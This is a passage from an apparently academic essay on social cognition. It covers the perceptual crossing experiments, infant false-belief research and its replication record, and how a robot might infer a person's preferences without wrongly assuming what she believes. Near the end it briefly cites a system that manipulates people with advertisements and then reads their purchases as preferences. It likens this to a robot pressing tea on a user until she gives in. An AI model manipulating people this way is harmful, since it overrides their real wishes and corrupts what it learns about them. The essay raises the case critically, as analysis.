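In *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010) distinguish three roles that interaction could play in understanding others: contextual factor, enabling condition and constitutive element. Di Paolo and De Jaegher later illustrated the first two with a jigsaw puzzle. The lighting in the room is a contextual factor because it affects how quickly you finish but not whether you can do the puzzle. Being able to tell shapes and colours apart and having learned at some point how to handle the pieces are enabling conditions, because you could not do the puzzle without them. A constitutive element, such as fitting the pieces together, is part of the process itself and has to be present while it happens.

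Hardly anyone denies that interaction provides context, or that children need it to develop normal social understanding. Overgaard and Michael cite theory-theorists who say that children learn about minds largely through dealing with other people. De Jaegher and colleagues go further and claim that interaction can be a constituent of social cognition and can even replace mechanisms inside the individual.

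In their interactive brain hypothesis, Di Paolo and De Jaegher propose that the brain mechanisms people use to understand others acquired their functions through interaction. They propose that these mechanisms still depend on those of skilled interaction, even when a person is only watching or thinking about someone. In one experiment they cite, training people not to imitate a finger movement later made them better at taking another person's visual point of view. They accept that the brain matters and that some people do reason about others' mental states. In 2012 they acknowledged that they knew of no direct evidence that mindreading is a specialised use of interactive mechanisms.

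### The perceptual crossing experiment

The main evidence for the constitutive claim is an experiment by Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*. They wanted to know how little information people need to recognise that they have met another person, so they reduced it to a single on-off signal.

Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, describe the set-up in detail. Ten pairs of people took part, with the members of each pair blindfolded in separate rooms. Each participant used a mouse to move an avatar, four pixels wide, along an invisible line of 600 pixels whose ends joined to form a loop. Whenever the avatar touched something, the participant felt a tap on one finger of the other hand. There were three things to touch:

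- the other participant's avatar, in which case both of them felt the tap
- a fixed object, which only one of them could feel
- a "shadow" that stayed 50 pixels from the other participant's avatar and copied all its movements

When one person touched the other's shadow, only the person touching it felt a tap. *Embodied Rationality Through Game Theoretic Glasses* compares meeting the avatar to making eye contact, and meeting the shadow to looking at someone who is looking away.

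The participants knew they might meet a fixed object, a moving object and their partner, but not that the moving object copied their partner. They had to click whenever they thought they had met their partner, in three five-minute sessions, according to *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*. The table shows what they touched and what they had been touching when they clicked.

| Object | Share of taps | Share of clicks | Clicks relative to taps |
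|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's avatar | 52% | 66% | 1.26 |
| Partner's shadow | 15% | 23% | 1.51 |
| Fixed object | 33% | 11% | 0.33 |

About two-thirds of the clicks were right, mostly because participants met the partner more often than the shadow. The last column shows that a tap from the shadow was at least as likely to lead to a click as a tap from the partner. The partner accounted for 78 per cent of the taps from moving things and 74 per cent of the clicks on them. Participants would have done about as well by clicking at random whenever they felt something that moved.

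This happened because people usually turned round after a tap and went back over the place where they had felt it. If they had touched the fixed object, they found it again in the same spot and soon recognised it. If they had touched the shadow, the partner had felt nothing and kept going, so the shadow usually moved away. If they had touched the partner's avatar, both people kept turning round and meeting again. Lenay and Stewart describe this as an attractor, a pattern that the pair tended to fall into and stay in. It arose because both were searching, and neither had to know which contacts were with the partner.

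The arrangement sometimes failed. If the partner was moving back and forth over a fixed object, her shadow made the same movement 50 pixels away, and anyone who found the shadow was likely to click.

Lenay and Stewart then made the task easier to learn from by giving each kind of object its own sound (a car horn, a lorry horn or a bicycle bell). They asked 20 participants to work out which sound belonged to which object. The moving object was either an attached shadow or a replay of the partner's earlier movements. The share of participants who matched all three correctly rose from 65 per cent in the first two-minute session to 85 per cent in the fourth. With the sounds, individuals could learn to tell who was responding to them.

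Later experiments have varied the task. In *The Feeling Is Mutual*, pairs played as a team over 20 one-minute trials, and each player could click once per trial. Players had a clearer sense of the other's presence when both recognised each other, but not when only one did. In *A Minimal Turing Test*, participants judged whether they were interacting with a human or a bot, and the experiment also included replayed movements from a real interaction. A passive participant could mistake the recording for a live partner, so to tell the difference, participants had to move and see whether the other avatar responded.

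The tendency to stay together can be much weaker than in the first experiment. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism*, participants met their partner's avatar 96 times on average, the shadow 86 times and the fixed object 62 times. They met the partner only about 12 per cent more often than the shadow, whereas in the first experiment the partner accounted for more than three times as many taps as the shadow. The comparison is rough because the two studies counted contacts differently, but it suggests that the joint dynamics are not always the main reason participants find their partners.

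Researchers have also built simulated versions, in which they can inspect everything inside the agents. Froese and Di Paolo modelled perceptual crossing, and Lenay and Stewart cite their work on how two searches can produce an attractor. *Imitation by social interaction?* analyses an agent-based model of a related imitation task, in which each participant has a body that the other can feel and a separate "gaze" that the other cannot. Researchers can use such models to test how far simple agents get through interaction, but an agent's success does not show that people use the same method.

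### Does the interaction do any of the understanding?

Overgaard and Michael accept the results of the first perceptual crossing experiment but reject the conclusion that interaction was part of the participants' social cognition. Participants made their judgements by clicking, and they clicked just as readily on a shadow, when no interaction was taking place. This would be explained by a simple rule that anything moving is the other person. The interaction gave them more opportunities to apply the rule to the right object.

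An interactionist could answer that what matters is getting the judgement right, and that the interaction explains why most clicks were right. Overgaard and Michael reply by imagining a version in which participants receive an electric shock whenever they stray from their partner. The shocks would also increase the share of correct clicks, but nobody would call the shock machine part of the participants' thinking. They are more impressed by the version with sounds, in which the interaction did seem to be part of how people worked out which object was responding to them. Even there, each person still had to hear the sounds and learn what they meant. On this reading, interaction can be part of social cognition without replacing what goes on in individual heads.

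Schönherr objects that an individual explanation can include both players. One player's behaviour does not explain why the pair stayed together, but both players' behaviour does, together with the taps each received. The same is true when two people lift a pushchair onto a bus, which poses no problem for theory-theory. De Jaegher and Di Paolo could reply that the pattern still belongs to the pair, but that would not rule out explaining it by what each member contributes.

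Herschbach (2012), in *On the role of social interaction in social cognition*, proposes a mechanistic alternative in which the mechanisms of social cognition can remain inside individuals and interaction is the setting in which they operate. Schönherr reports that Herschbach asks how something that happens between people could be a constituent of a neural mechanism inside one of them. Schönherr notes a possible reply, which is that this objection would also seem to count against philosophers who think a mind can extend beyond the skull, for instance into a notebook. The disagreement is then partly about where to draw the boundary of a mechanism, and an engineer who has to make the whole system work can leave that open.

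The experiment is useful to engineers whoever is right about the boundary, because it shows that two agents that respond to each other can reliably end up in the right place even though neither can tell that it is there. But the participants only had to find each other. They did not have to discover what their partner wanted, and their partner had no false beliefs that mattered to the task.

### When an interaction depends on what someone believes

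Schönherr challenges interactionists with cases where it does matter. In an experiment with 18-month-olds, an adult leaves a toy in a box, someone moves it to another box, and the adult then tries to open the first box. The infants help her get the toy from its new place if she was away during the move, but help her open the first box if she saw the move. This is a live interaction, and the infants are too young to reason consciously about beliefs or draw on stories.

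Gallagher argues that the infant does not have to infer a belief. The infant has seen whether the adult was there for the move and can see what she is doing now, and together these show what she intends and how the infant can join in. Schönherr replies that the infant must still connect the adult's absence with her intention, which requires something like a rule that people intend to look for things where they last saw them. Such a rule already attributes a mental state. If Gallagher says instead that the infant starts from what it can do to help, he has to explain how it knows what kind of help is needed.

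The household robot that learned from watching many kitchens is in a similar position. It has no variable for Ana's belief, but it has to keep track of what she was and wasn't there to see. Gallagher may be right that this doesn't involve inferring a hidden state, but a designer still needs the robot to retain and use information about Ana's point of view.

Some interactionists say that mindreading is the wrong thing to explain, because it plays a small part in daily life. Overgaard and Michael grant that we can drive on a busy road by assuming that others will follow the rules, and that we can order a meal without thinking about what the waiter believes. But on a first date, people watch constantly for signs of boredom or interest, even when nothing has gone wrong, because they care what the other person thinks. Asking outright every few minutes would not help. A machine whose job is to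 find out what someone wants is, in this respect, more like the person on the date than the customer in the restaurant. Di Paolo and De Jaegher, who are interactionists, accept that people sometimes reflect on each other's minds, so the remaining dispute is over how often people do this and what it depends on.

Being a participant may still help, because a participant can choose what to do next and so produce evidence that would not otherwise exist, as the players in the minimal Turing test have to. Schönherr argues that participation provides no privileged information, since someone who watches two people lift a pushchair can infer that they share a goal just as each of them can. That seems right about an exchange that has already taken place, but the robot that is unsure why Ana reached left can open the other cupboard and see whether she looks relieved. It may still need a model of her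 mind to know that this was worth trying.

### Mindshaping

The rules of the road make drivers predictable because drivers learn them and face penalties for breaking them. The philosophers Tadeusz Zawidzki and Victoria McGeer think that much of social understanding depends on people being made predictable in a similar way. In *Mindshaping* (2013), Zawidzki argues that people coordinate well largely because they have already shaped each other by imitating, teaching and enforcing norms. Almost any action is compatible with countless combinations of belief and desire, so guessing the right one would be hopeless if people had not first become similar enough for a few guesses to cover most cases.

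McGeer applies the idea to belief and desire. When Ana tells a friend that she wants to give up coffee, she describes her state of mind, but she also gives the friend a standard to hold her to. If she orders an espresso the next day, the friend may ask for an explanation, and Ana may change her order or take back what she said. People therefore work at being the kind of person who can be described in terms of beliefs and desires, which makes such descriptions more accurate than they would otherwise be.

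Mindshaping can reduce the enormous number of possibilities that inverse planning would otherwise have to consider. A robot that knows a household's customs can often predict what people there will do without a detailed model of each of them. People still need mindreading, however, to notice when someone has broken a norm or misunderstood it.

When people follow a norm, however, their behavior can be misleading evidence of what they want. Someone may eat a slice of the birthday cake her colleagues bought her even if she doesn't like cake. An IRL system that observed only the eating, and could not represent what her colleagues expected of her, would infer that she likes cake.

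## What do infants and young children show?

Children learn a good deal about what people want years before they can say what someone mistakenly believes. If they do this without representing beliefs, a machine might be able to as well. But a baby cannot tell anyone what she has understood, so researchers must infer it from her movements, what she hands to people and, most often, where she looks.

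Researchers mainly use two kinds of looking test with infants. A violation-of-expectation test measures how long an infant looks at an event, on the assumption that she looks longer when something surprises her. An anticipatory-looking test uses an eye-tracker to record where she looks just before something happens. In *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024) analysed 76 published and unpublished studies and concluded that infants look longer at things that appear new and also at things that conflict with their expectations. Experimenters therefore have to make sure that the surprising event does not look more unusual than the event it is compared with.

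### Responding to a live partner

Murray and Trevarthen (1985) ran the experiment that De Jaegher and Di Paolo mention, in which babies became upset at a recording of their mother. Babies aged 6 to 12 weeks interacted with their mothers over closed-circuit television. The researchers then played each baby a recording of its mother from earlier in the session, so her behavior no longer depended on what the baby did.

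Critics replied that young babies may get fussier as a session goes on. Nadel, Carchon and colleagues (1999), in *Expectancies for social contingency in 2-month-olds*, tested this with ten babies by adding a second live period after the recording and making the switches to and from the recording seamless. During the recording, the babies smiled less, looked at their mothers less and frowned more. When the mothers were live again, seven of the ten cheered up, which growing fussiness cannot explain. According to the review *Intersubjectivity and the Emergence of Words*, infants react to the recording by 4 months, but only some studies have found a reaction before then.

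Babies may also distinguish live from recorded video when nobody else is involved. In *Facing the perfect contingency*, Reddy, Chisholm and colleagues (2007) showed fourteen 9-week-olds live and recorded videos of themselves, and the babies responded differently to the two. So a baby who reacts to a recording of her mother may only be detecting whether what she sees depends on what she does. Detecting this would help her find a responsive partner, as it helped the players in the perceptual crossing experiment, but it would not tell her what the partner wants.

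Being picked up requires more, because the baby has to anticipate what someone is about to do. Reddy, Markova and Wallot (2013), in *Anticipatory Adjustments to Being Picked Up in Infancy*, laid eighteen 3-month-olds on a mat with over a thousand pressure sensors. Their mothers chatted to them, reached towards them and picked them up. Only two babies adjusted their arms, legs, head or chin during the chat, but 12 did as their mother reached for them, before she touched them. They typically raised or widened their arms, or stiffened or tucked up their legs. Thirteen babies thrashed about during the approach, but only three did once their mother's hands were in place. Babies with better neck control or muscle tone were no more likely to prepare themselves.

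The researchers also followed ten babies from 2 to 4 months. The babies adjusted to the approaching arms at every age, but the difference from the chat was clear only at 3 and 4 months. Other studies have found that infants don't anticipate actions directed at objects until 6 to 12 months, so they seem to anticipate actions directed at themselves earlier. *Embodied intersubjective engagement in mother–infant tactile communication* compared Japanese and Scottish mother–infant pairs and found that picking up the baby was more efficient and more of a joint activity at 9 months than at 6.

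These results fit the interactionist account well. The baby does her part in a shared action at an age when few researchers would think she has a theory of her mother's mind, and a learned connection between approaching arms and being lifted would be enough to explain her behavior. But this success is narrow, because the mother has decided what they will do and the baby only has to go along with it.

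Live interaction also affects what infants learn. The review of early words describes an experiment in which 9-month-olds from English-speaking families could still hear differences between Mandarin sounds after 12 sessions with Mandarin speakers. Infants usually lose this ability at about that age if they do not hear the language, and those who had the same speakers on video or audio lost it. *In the Living Room and Across the Screen* reports that toddlers in their second year are more likely to copy someone on a video call than the same person in a recorded video. These findings support the claim that interaction is an enabling condition for some learning, although an infant can learn speech sounds without knowing what the speaker wants.

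### Goals and effort

Woodward (1998) had infants repeatedly watch a hand reach for one of two toys, then switched the toys' positions. In one test, the hand moved to the same place and so grasped the other toy, while in the second it took a new path to the original toy. Infants of 6 and 9 months looked longer when the hand grasped the other toy than when it took a new path, and 5-month-olds showed a weaker form of this pattern. When a rod rather than a hand touched the toy, 9-month-olds did not show the pattern. They seemed to expect a person, but not a rod, to keep going for the same toy.

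Reaching is the simplest case because the goal is right next to the hand. *Infants and toddlers leverage their understanding of action goals to evaluate agents* (2023) reviews studies in which someone opens a box to get what is inside. Infants of 5 to 10 months are more likely to take opening the box as the goal. An infant of this age watching Ana in her kitchen might conclude that she likes opening the left cupboard.

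Anticipatory looking provides weaker evidence that infants predict actions from goals, even for simple reaches. In a replication across several laboratories, Ganglmayer and colleagues (2019) found that infants looked ahead to the place where the hand had gone before rather than to the object it had reached for.

Gergely and Csibra explain early understanding of goals by what they call the teleological stance. The infant relates an action to the state of affairs it brings about and the physical constraints of the situation, and assumes that agents reach their goals by the most efficient means the situation allows. In an experiment they published with colleagues in 1995, 12-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a large one. The researchers then took the barrier away. Infants looked longer when the small circle made its familiar jump than when it took a new, straight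 path. Infants who had first watched the circle jump with no barrier in its way did not look longer at the jump.

The infant does not have to attribute mental states to do this, because the goal is a possible state of the world and the constraints are the real ones. The teleological stance is close to the TrueBelief model in the food-truck experiment. It should work whenever people are right about their surroundings and fail when they are wrong, for the same reason TrueBelief does.

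It is not clear how widely children use the expectation that agents act efficiently. *Adults, but not preschoolers or toddlers integrate situational constraints* tested where people look when they anticipate an agent's action and the situation limits what the agent can do. Adults took the constraints into account, but toddlers and preschoolers did not. A child may recognise that a completed action was inefficient without being able to use efficiency to predict the next one in time.

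Liu and colleagues (2017) found that 10-month-olds can use effort to work out how much an agent values something. In their animations, a character would jump over a low wall to reach one target but turned back at a medium one. For the other target, it jumped the medium wall and turned back at a high one. If we write V for the value of a target and c for the effort of a jump, the character's choices imply:

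c(low) < V(first target) < c(medium) < V(second target) < c(high)

The second target must therefore be worth more to the character. When the character could then reach both targets without effort, infants looked longer if it chose the first. They had never seen it choose between the two, so they could not have expected it to repeat an earlier choice. The result was similar when the character had to climb slopes or jump across gaps.

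The infants inferred value from effort, which is a simple form of inverse reinforcement learning. This inference also resembles the part of Baker and colleagues' model that NoCost leaves out. The infants did not need to consider what the character believed, because the character could see the walls.

### Preferences and helping

By about 12 months, infants can use a person's past choices, her reactions to each object and what she said about them to predict which of two objects she will pick, according to *The Development of Infants' Use of Novel Verbal Information*. By 24 months, they can also take into account the options that were available. This matters because taking a red ball from a box of mostly red balls is only weak evidence that someone likes red. In *Young children integrate current observations, priors and agent information*, toddlers watched a puppet take coloured balls out of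 a box one at a time, and the researchers measured how much the toddlers' pupils widened at each ball, as a sign of surprise. The 24-month-olds' reactions depended on both the mix of colours in the box and the puppet's bias towards a colour.

A child could do all this and still assume that everyone shares her tastes. Repacholi and Gopnik (1997) gave toddlers crackers and raw broccoli, and nearly all preferred the crackers. An experimenter then tasted both. With some children, she showed delight at the broccoli and disgust at the crackers. She then held out her hand and asked for some food. The 14-month-olds mostly gave her whatever they liked, but the 18-month-olds gave her what she had enjoyed, even when it was the broccoli.

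The 18-month-old may not have a concept of desire. She may have learned only that this person smiles at broccoli, which would be enough for her to give the person the right food. The 14-month-old makes a mistake that is more serious for value learning, because she uses her own reward function in place of the other person's. A machine has no tastes of its own, but it can make the same mistake if its designers build in a strong prior about what people like.

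Toddlers of 18 months also help with actions. Warneken and Tomasello (2006) tested 24 of them on ten tasks in which an adult ran into trouble. For instance, he dropped a clothes peg and could not reach it, or walked into a closed cabinet with his arms full of magazines. Each task had a similar-looking control version in which he did not need help, such as one where he threw the peg down on purpose. In six of the ten tasks, the toddlers helped significantly more often when he needed it, and 22 of the 24 helped at least once.

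To help, a toddler has to tell a failed action from a successful one, which requires some idea of what the adult was trying to do. The adult was never wrong about anything relevant to the task. He knew where the peg was and that the door was shut, so a child who assumed that he saw things as they were would help him correctly.

### False beliefs in spoken tests

When Wimmer and Perner (1983) told children the story of Maxi and his chocolate, none of those aged 3 to 4 consistently pointed to the cupboard where he had left it. Among those aged 4 to 6, 57 per cent did, as did 86 per cent of those aged 6 to 9. The youngest children tended to point to where the chocolate really was, rather than guessing, which is the answer the TrueBelief model would produce.

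Children passed later, easier versions of the task at younger ages. Wellman, Cross and Watson (2001) combined 178 studies and found that children of two and a half were wrong more than 80 per cent of the time. They reached 50 per cent correct at about three years and eight months, and improved steadily after that. Some changes to the task helped at every age, such as making the character's mistake part of a trick. But none removed the shift from mostly wrong answers to mostly right ones, so a badly worded question probably doesn't explain all of the younger children's failure.

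To pass a spoken test, a child must not only understand belief but also follow a story, remember it and resist saying where the chocolate is. In other tasks, children show some understanding of knowledge earlier. Zimmer (2025) reports in *Implicit Theory of Mind in Neurotypical and Neurodivergent Social Cognitive Development* that 27-month-olds in a looking experiment with 199 toddlers could tell "know" from "think" and preferred to rely on the speaker who said "know". O'Neill (1996) found that 2-year-olds who wanted a parent to fetch a toy were more likely to indicate where it was if the parent had not seen someone put it there.

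### False beliefs without words

Onishi and Baillargeon (2005) used neither a story nor a question. Their 15-month-olds watched an actor hide a toy in one of two boxes. In some cases, the toy then moved to the other box while she could not see it. In those cases, infants looked longer if she reached into the box that now held the toy than if she reached into the one where she had left it. They seemed to expect her to act on her false belief, more than two years before most children pass a spoken test. *Interest contagion in violation-of-expectation-based false-belief tasks* describes the debate that followed, in which some researchers accepted that infants were predicting the actor's behaviour but thought they were using something weaker than a representation of belief.

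Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007) obtained a similar result by recording where 25-month-olds looked in anticipation of an actor's reach. The actor watched a puppet put a ball into one of two boxes, each under its own window. A light and a sound then signalled that she was about to reach through one of the windows. After two such rounds, the ball disappeared while her back was turned, and most of the 20 children looked towards the window above the box where she should have thought it was. The ball was no longer in either box, so they could not have been looking at its real location.

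Other experiments measured what toddlers do. In Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello (2009), 18-month-olds either fetched an adult's toy or helped her open an empty box, depending on what she had seen. The results for 16-month-olds pointed the same way but were less clear. In these tasks the toddler responds to an action the adult has already begun, so Knudsen and Liszkowski (2012) tested whether toddlers would step in before the adult made a mistake. An adult left her toy in one of two places. While she was away, someone removed it and put things she wanted to avoid in both places. When she came back, 18-month-olds mostly warned her about the place where she thought her toy was. If she had no idea where it was, they warned her about both places equally.

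*Toddlers' social evaluations of agents who act on false beliefs* (2022) reports an experiment that resembles the example of Ana's kitchen. Two helper puppets knew which of two toys another puppet wanted. The toys were in separate boxes, and someone swapped them. One helper then opened the box that now held the wanted toy, and the other opened the box that had held it before the swap. If the helpers had seen the swap, 15-month-olds preferred the one who opened the box with the wanted toy. If the helpers had not seen it, the toddlers preferred the one who opened the wrong box, apparently because that puppet had meant to help.

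Priewasser and colleagues (2018) explain the helping experiment without appealing to beliefs. On their view, toddlers apply the teleological stance, which means they consider what there is good reason to do. An adult who comes back to find the toy gone from its place needs the toy, so the toddler fetches it. An adult who watched the toy move and then went to the other box must have another purpose, so the toddler helps her open it. Gallagher interprets the experiment similarly, and Schönherr's reply applies here too, since the toddler must still treat an adult who was absent differently from one who was present.

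### The replication record

Many of the results from wordless tests have proved hard to replicate. Kulke and Rakoczy (2018) reviewed 65 published and unpublished studies, as described in the report of ManyBabies 2, a multi-laboratory project, in Zimmer's thesis. Partial replications and failures outnumbered full replications with every method. In some of the partial replications, children anticipated correctly when the agent had a true belief but looked about equally at both places when she had a false one.

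One of the most telling replication failures involved Southgate's own experiment. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis and colleagues (2021) repeated it with a larger sample and with some of the original researchers taking part, but did not find the original effect. In several studies of this kind, many children did not look ahead correctly even in the practice rounds, where nobody had a false belief. If the films do not make children anticipate anything, the false-belief part of the test provides little evidence for or against their understanding of false beliefs.

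ManyBabies 2 tried to fix this problem by bringing together researchers who had found early belief understanding and researchers who had failed to replicate it. They agreed in advance on a new film and an analysis plan. *Action anticipation based on an agent's epistemic state in toddlers and adults* (Schuwerk, Kampis and colleagues, 2025) reports the results for 521 toddlers aged 18 to 27 months and 703 adults.

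In the film, a bear chases a mouse through a tunnel shaped like an upside-down Y, with a box at each exit. In four practice rounds, the mouse goes through the tunnel and hides in one of the boxes, and the bear follows. The eye-tracker records which exit the viewer watches while the bear is out of sight. In the test, the mouse hides in one box and then moves to the other. The bear sees all of this in the knowledge version, but in the ignorance version it sees the mouse enter the tunnel and is away for the rest. The bear then enters the tunnel, and the picture freezes for four seconds.

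In the practice rounds, both groups looked at the correct exit more often than chance. In the test, the researchers expected viewers to look more at the mouse's exit when the bear knew where the mouse was. The table shows the time viewers spent looking at the mouse's exit as a share of the time they spent looking at either exit, estimated with a statistical model.

| Viewers | Bear knows | Bear does not know |
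|---|---|---|
| Adults | 58% | 38% |
| Toddlers | 56% | 66% |

The adults behaved as predicted. The toddlers looked at the mouse's exit in both versions, but looked more when the bear did not know the mouse was there. The data favoured a model with this reversed difference over one without it by a factor of about 21. Toddlers' first looks gave only weak evidence of any difference, and older toddlers did no better than younger ones.

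Zimmer and her colleagues suggest that toddlers may have forgotten the first box in the ignorance version, because the bear was away for longer. They also suggest that the knowledge version may have demanded too much attention, because viewers had to follow the mouse while noticing that the bear was watching. Adults did look back and forth between the two animals about twice as often as toddlers. But toddlers who looked back and forth more did not anticipate any better, which counts against attention as the main explanation.

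The project has not yet tested false beliefs, only the simpler distinction between knowing and not knowing, which most theories predict toddlers can make. The researchers warned beforehand that a negative result would not prove that toddlers can't make it. They had designed the film to allow a later comparison with false beliefs, and toddlers might have found a simpler film easier to follow. Still, the result makes it much harder to rely on anticipatory looking as evidence that 2-year-olds track beliefs. The studies of helping and warning use other methods, so this result does not refute them, but they are mostly small and need replication on a similar scale.

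### The logical problem

Even if every experiment replicated, researchers would still disagree about what the children represented. Nobody can see a belief, so a child must infer one from something observable, such as where the actor was looking when the toy moved. In principle, a child could also predict the actor's behaviour directly from that observation, without attributing a belief. Perner and Ruffman (2005) suggested that the infants in Onishi and Baillargeon's experiment might have followed the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. For any single test that a mindreader would pass, some rule about behaviour gives the same answer, which philosophers call the logical problem.

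A set of tests can show better than a single test whether a child is reasoning about what someone knows or following direct rules that link events to behaviour. Suppose there are *n* ways of finding out that someone has missed an event, such as seeing her turn away, leave the room or put on a blindfold, and *m* things she might then do differently, such as searching in the wrong place, asking a question or looking surprised. A child who relies on direct rules needs one for each combination, or *n* × *m* rules, while a child who first infers that the person does not know, and predicts her behaviour from that, needs only *n* + *m* connections. With ten of each, that is 100 rules or 20 connections. If the child learns a new sign of ignorance and immediately applies it to all ten behaviours, it becomes much more plausible that the child is reasoning about what the person knows.

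Senju and colleagues (2011) ran a test like this with 18-month-olds. Some infants played with an opaque blindfold, and others with a trick blindfold that looked the same but was see-through. They then watched an actor wearing a blindfold while a puppet moved an object. Only the infants who had worn the opaque blindfold looked to where the actor would have thought the object was. Both groups saw the same scene, so a rule about visible behaviour alone can't explain the difference. A sceptic could add the infant's own experience to the rule, but a rule that depends on what the infant knows about seeing is hard to distinguish from a concept of seeing. One weakness of the experiment is that it relied on anticipatory looking.

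The same reasoning applies to machines. If different signs that Ana missed the swap all affect the robot's predictions through a single internal variable, the robot has at least an implicit model of her knowledge. A table of separate rules would have no such variable.

### Minimal theory of mind

Apperly and Butterfill (2009) proposed that people have two systems for following what others think. One is present in infancy and remains in adulthood. It is fast and needs little attention, but can handle only certain kinds of problem. The other develops later, with language and self-control, and can reason about any belief, but it is slower and takes more effort. This would explain how infants might pass a looking test while 3-year-olds fail a spoken one.

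Butterfill and Apperly later described what the fast system might represent, and called this a minimal theory of mind. The system tracks which objects a person has encountered, meaning roughly that they were close enough to her and in her line of sight. A person registers an object at the place where she most recently encountered it, and the system predicts that she will act as if the object were there. Ana last encountered the coffee in the left cupboard, so she registers it there, and the system predicts that she will reach left.

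Registration can therefore substitute for false belief in Ana's case and in nearly all the infant experiments. It also requires little storage. In the kitchen with ten objects, the robot needs only ten records, rather than a probability for every possible arrangement.

A system that tracks only objects and places should fail when someone is mistaken about what an object is. Suppose Ana picks up a jar of salt, thinking it is sugar. She registers the jar in the right place, so the system will not detect her mistake before she puts salt in her coffee. Low and Watts (2013) found this pattern in the anticipatory looks of children and adults, who did well when a character was wrong about an object's location but not when he was wrong about its identity. However, Kulke and Rakoczy reviewed replications of this study among others, and Scott and Baillargeon (2009) reported that 18-month-olds could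 deal with a false belief about which of two toy penguins someone was looking at. The evidence for this limit is therefore as unsettled as the evidence for early belief understanding in general.

Moll, Ni and Stekeler (2022) offer a two-stage account of development that is more favourable to interactionists. They think that children's understanding of beliefs begins as a practical ability to respond to a misinformed person who is with them, and that only at preschool age can children stand back, compare that person's view with the facts and predict what she will do. Toddlers might therefore fail to anticipate what a cartoon bear will do and still warn a misinformed adult in the same room. If they are right, interactive tests should replicate better than films, but the results so far do not clearly support that.

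Minimal theory of mind falls between the representational and interactionist accounts. It attributes something to the other person that can be out of date, so it is more than a response to what that person is doing now. But it does not need a concept of belief, and a system could implement it with a short list of who last saw what.

### Where early help goes wrong

According to Poulin-Dubois (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Childhood*, children understand other people's basic desires before they understand false beliefs. Wellman and Liu (2004) gave 75 preschoolers a series of tasks designed to be as similar as possible. Of the children, 95 per cent could predict that someone would choose a snack the child disliked, but only 59 per cent could say what a person who had never looked inside a misleading box would think was in it.

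So before children can reliably reason about a person's beliefs, they can learn which food she prefers, which of two goals she values more, and which peg she has dropped. In all these cases the person can see what she is choosing between or trying to reach, so her beliefs about the situation match the facts, and the child can use the facts in their place. A robot could learn many of Ana's ordinary preferences under the same conditions, for instance by watching what she takes from an open shelf.

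A young child may misjudge what Ana wants when Ana cannot see the options. A child who had watched the swap and assumed that Ana knew about it would decide that she wanted tea. If the cupboard door were stuck, the child might force it open for her. The child would have correctly recognised that Ana was trying to open the door, but Ana would be no closer to her coffee. The child would also have no reason to warn her before she reached. If Knudsen and Liszkowski are right, some toddlers can give such a warning at 18 months, but a designer would be unwise to expect it from a system that had learned only what the spoken tests show 3-year-olds to know.

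Killen and colleagues (2011) told children a story in which someone helping to tidy up throws away a bag, not knowing that a classmate's cupcake is inside. Children who did not understand that the helper had a false belief were more likely to think she had meant to do something wrong. A machine that learned values from the same scene without accounting for what the helper knew would conclude that she wanted to get rid of the cupcake.

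## Can a machine learn what someone wants without assuming what she believes?

If a machine inferred that the helper wanted to get rid of the cupcake, it would be assuming she knew what was in the bag, even if its designers had never thought about her beliefs. A small calculation for Ana's kitchen shows how much such an assumption can matter.

### What one reach is worth

Ana has opened the left cupboard, where the coffee used to be and the tea now is. Suppose the robot considers two hypotheses. Under C, coffee is worth 2 to her and tea is worth 0. Under T, tea is worth 2 and coffee 0. The robot starts with equal confidence in each and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1, so it expects her to open the door she thinks has her favourite drink with probability

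e² / (e² + e⁰) = 7.39 / 8.39 ≈ 0.88

and the other door with probability 0.12. If it assumes that Ana knows where everything is, it will give T a probability of 0.88, because she opened the door with the tea behind it. If she missed the swap and wants coffee, the robot is confident and wrong.

Now let *q* be the probability that she still holds her old belief. If she wants coffee, she opens the left door with probability 0.88 when she holds the old belief and 0.12 when she knows about the swap. If she wants tea, these two figures change places. With equal priors, Bayes' theorem then gives:

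P(C | left) = 0.88*q* + 0.12(1 − *q*)

| Probability that she missed the swap (*q*) | Probability that she wants coffee |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 0.9 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.88 |

If the robot treats both beliefs as equally likely (*q* = 0.5), it learns nothing from Ana's reach. At *q* = 1, the reach is as informative as it would be from someone who knew all the facts, so Ana's mistake does not harm the inference as long as the robot knows about it. The robot cannot avoid making an assumption about her beliefs, because leaving them out in effect sets *q* to 0.

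### When the robot offers the wrong drink

Suppose the robot sets *q* to 0, decides that Ana wants tea, and offers her a cup, which she turns down. If the robot treats this as another noisy choice between tea and coffee, her refusal is 7.39 times as likely under C as under T. This cancels the evidence from her reach, and the probability of C returns to 0.5. A second refusal raises it to 0.88. The robot now has the right answer, but it got there by treating her reach as a slip, without correcting its assumption about her beliefs.

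These figures hold only if refusing tea amounts to choosing coffee, as it would if the robot offered both. If Ana gets nothing when she refuses, and getting nothing is worth 0 to her, then if she wants coffee she will be indifferent between tea and nothing, and will refuse half the time. One refusal then raises the probability of C from 0.12 to only 0.36, a second to 0.70 and a third to 0.91. The refusals must also be independent. If Ana says no twice because she has just burnt her tongue, the robot will overestimate how much it has learned.

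The repair works because Ana can see what is in the cup, so the robot's assumption that she knows the facts, which was false at the cupboard, is now true. Offering her a closed flask would bring the original problem back. Mistakes also have to do little harm, because there may be many of them. False beliefs, unlike slips, can all push the robot the same way. If the robot had seen ten such reaches, each at a cupboard whose contents someone had swapped, it would put the odds at about 485 million to one in favour of tea, and it would need ten refusals to get back to even.

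If Ana accepts the tea, that can mislead the robot too. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. A robot that kept pressing tea on Ana until she gave in could make the same mistake.

### Any behaviour fits any goal

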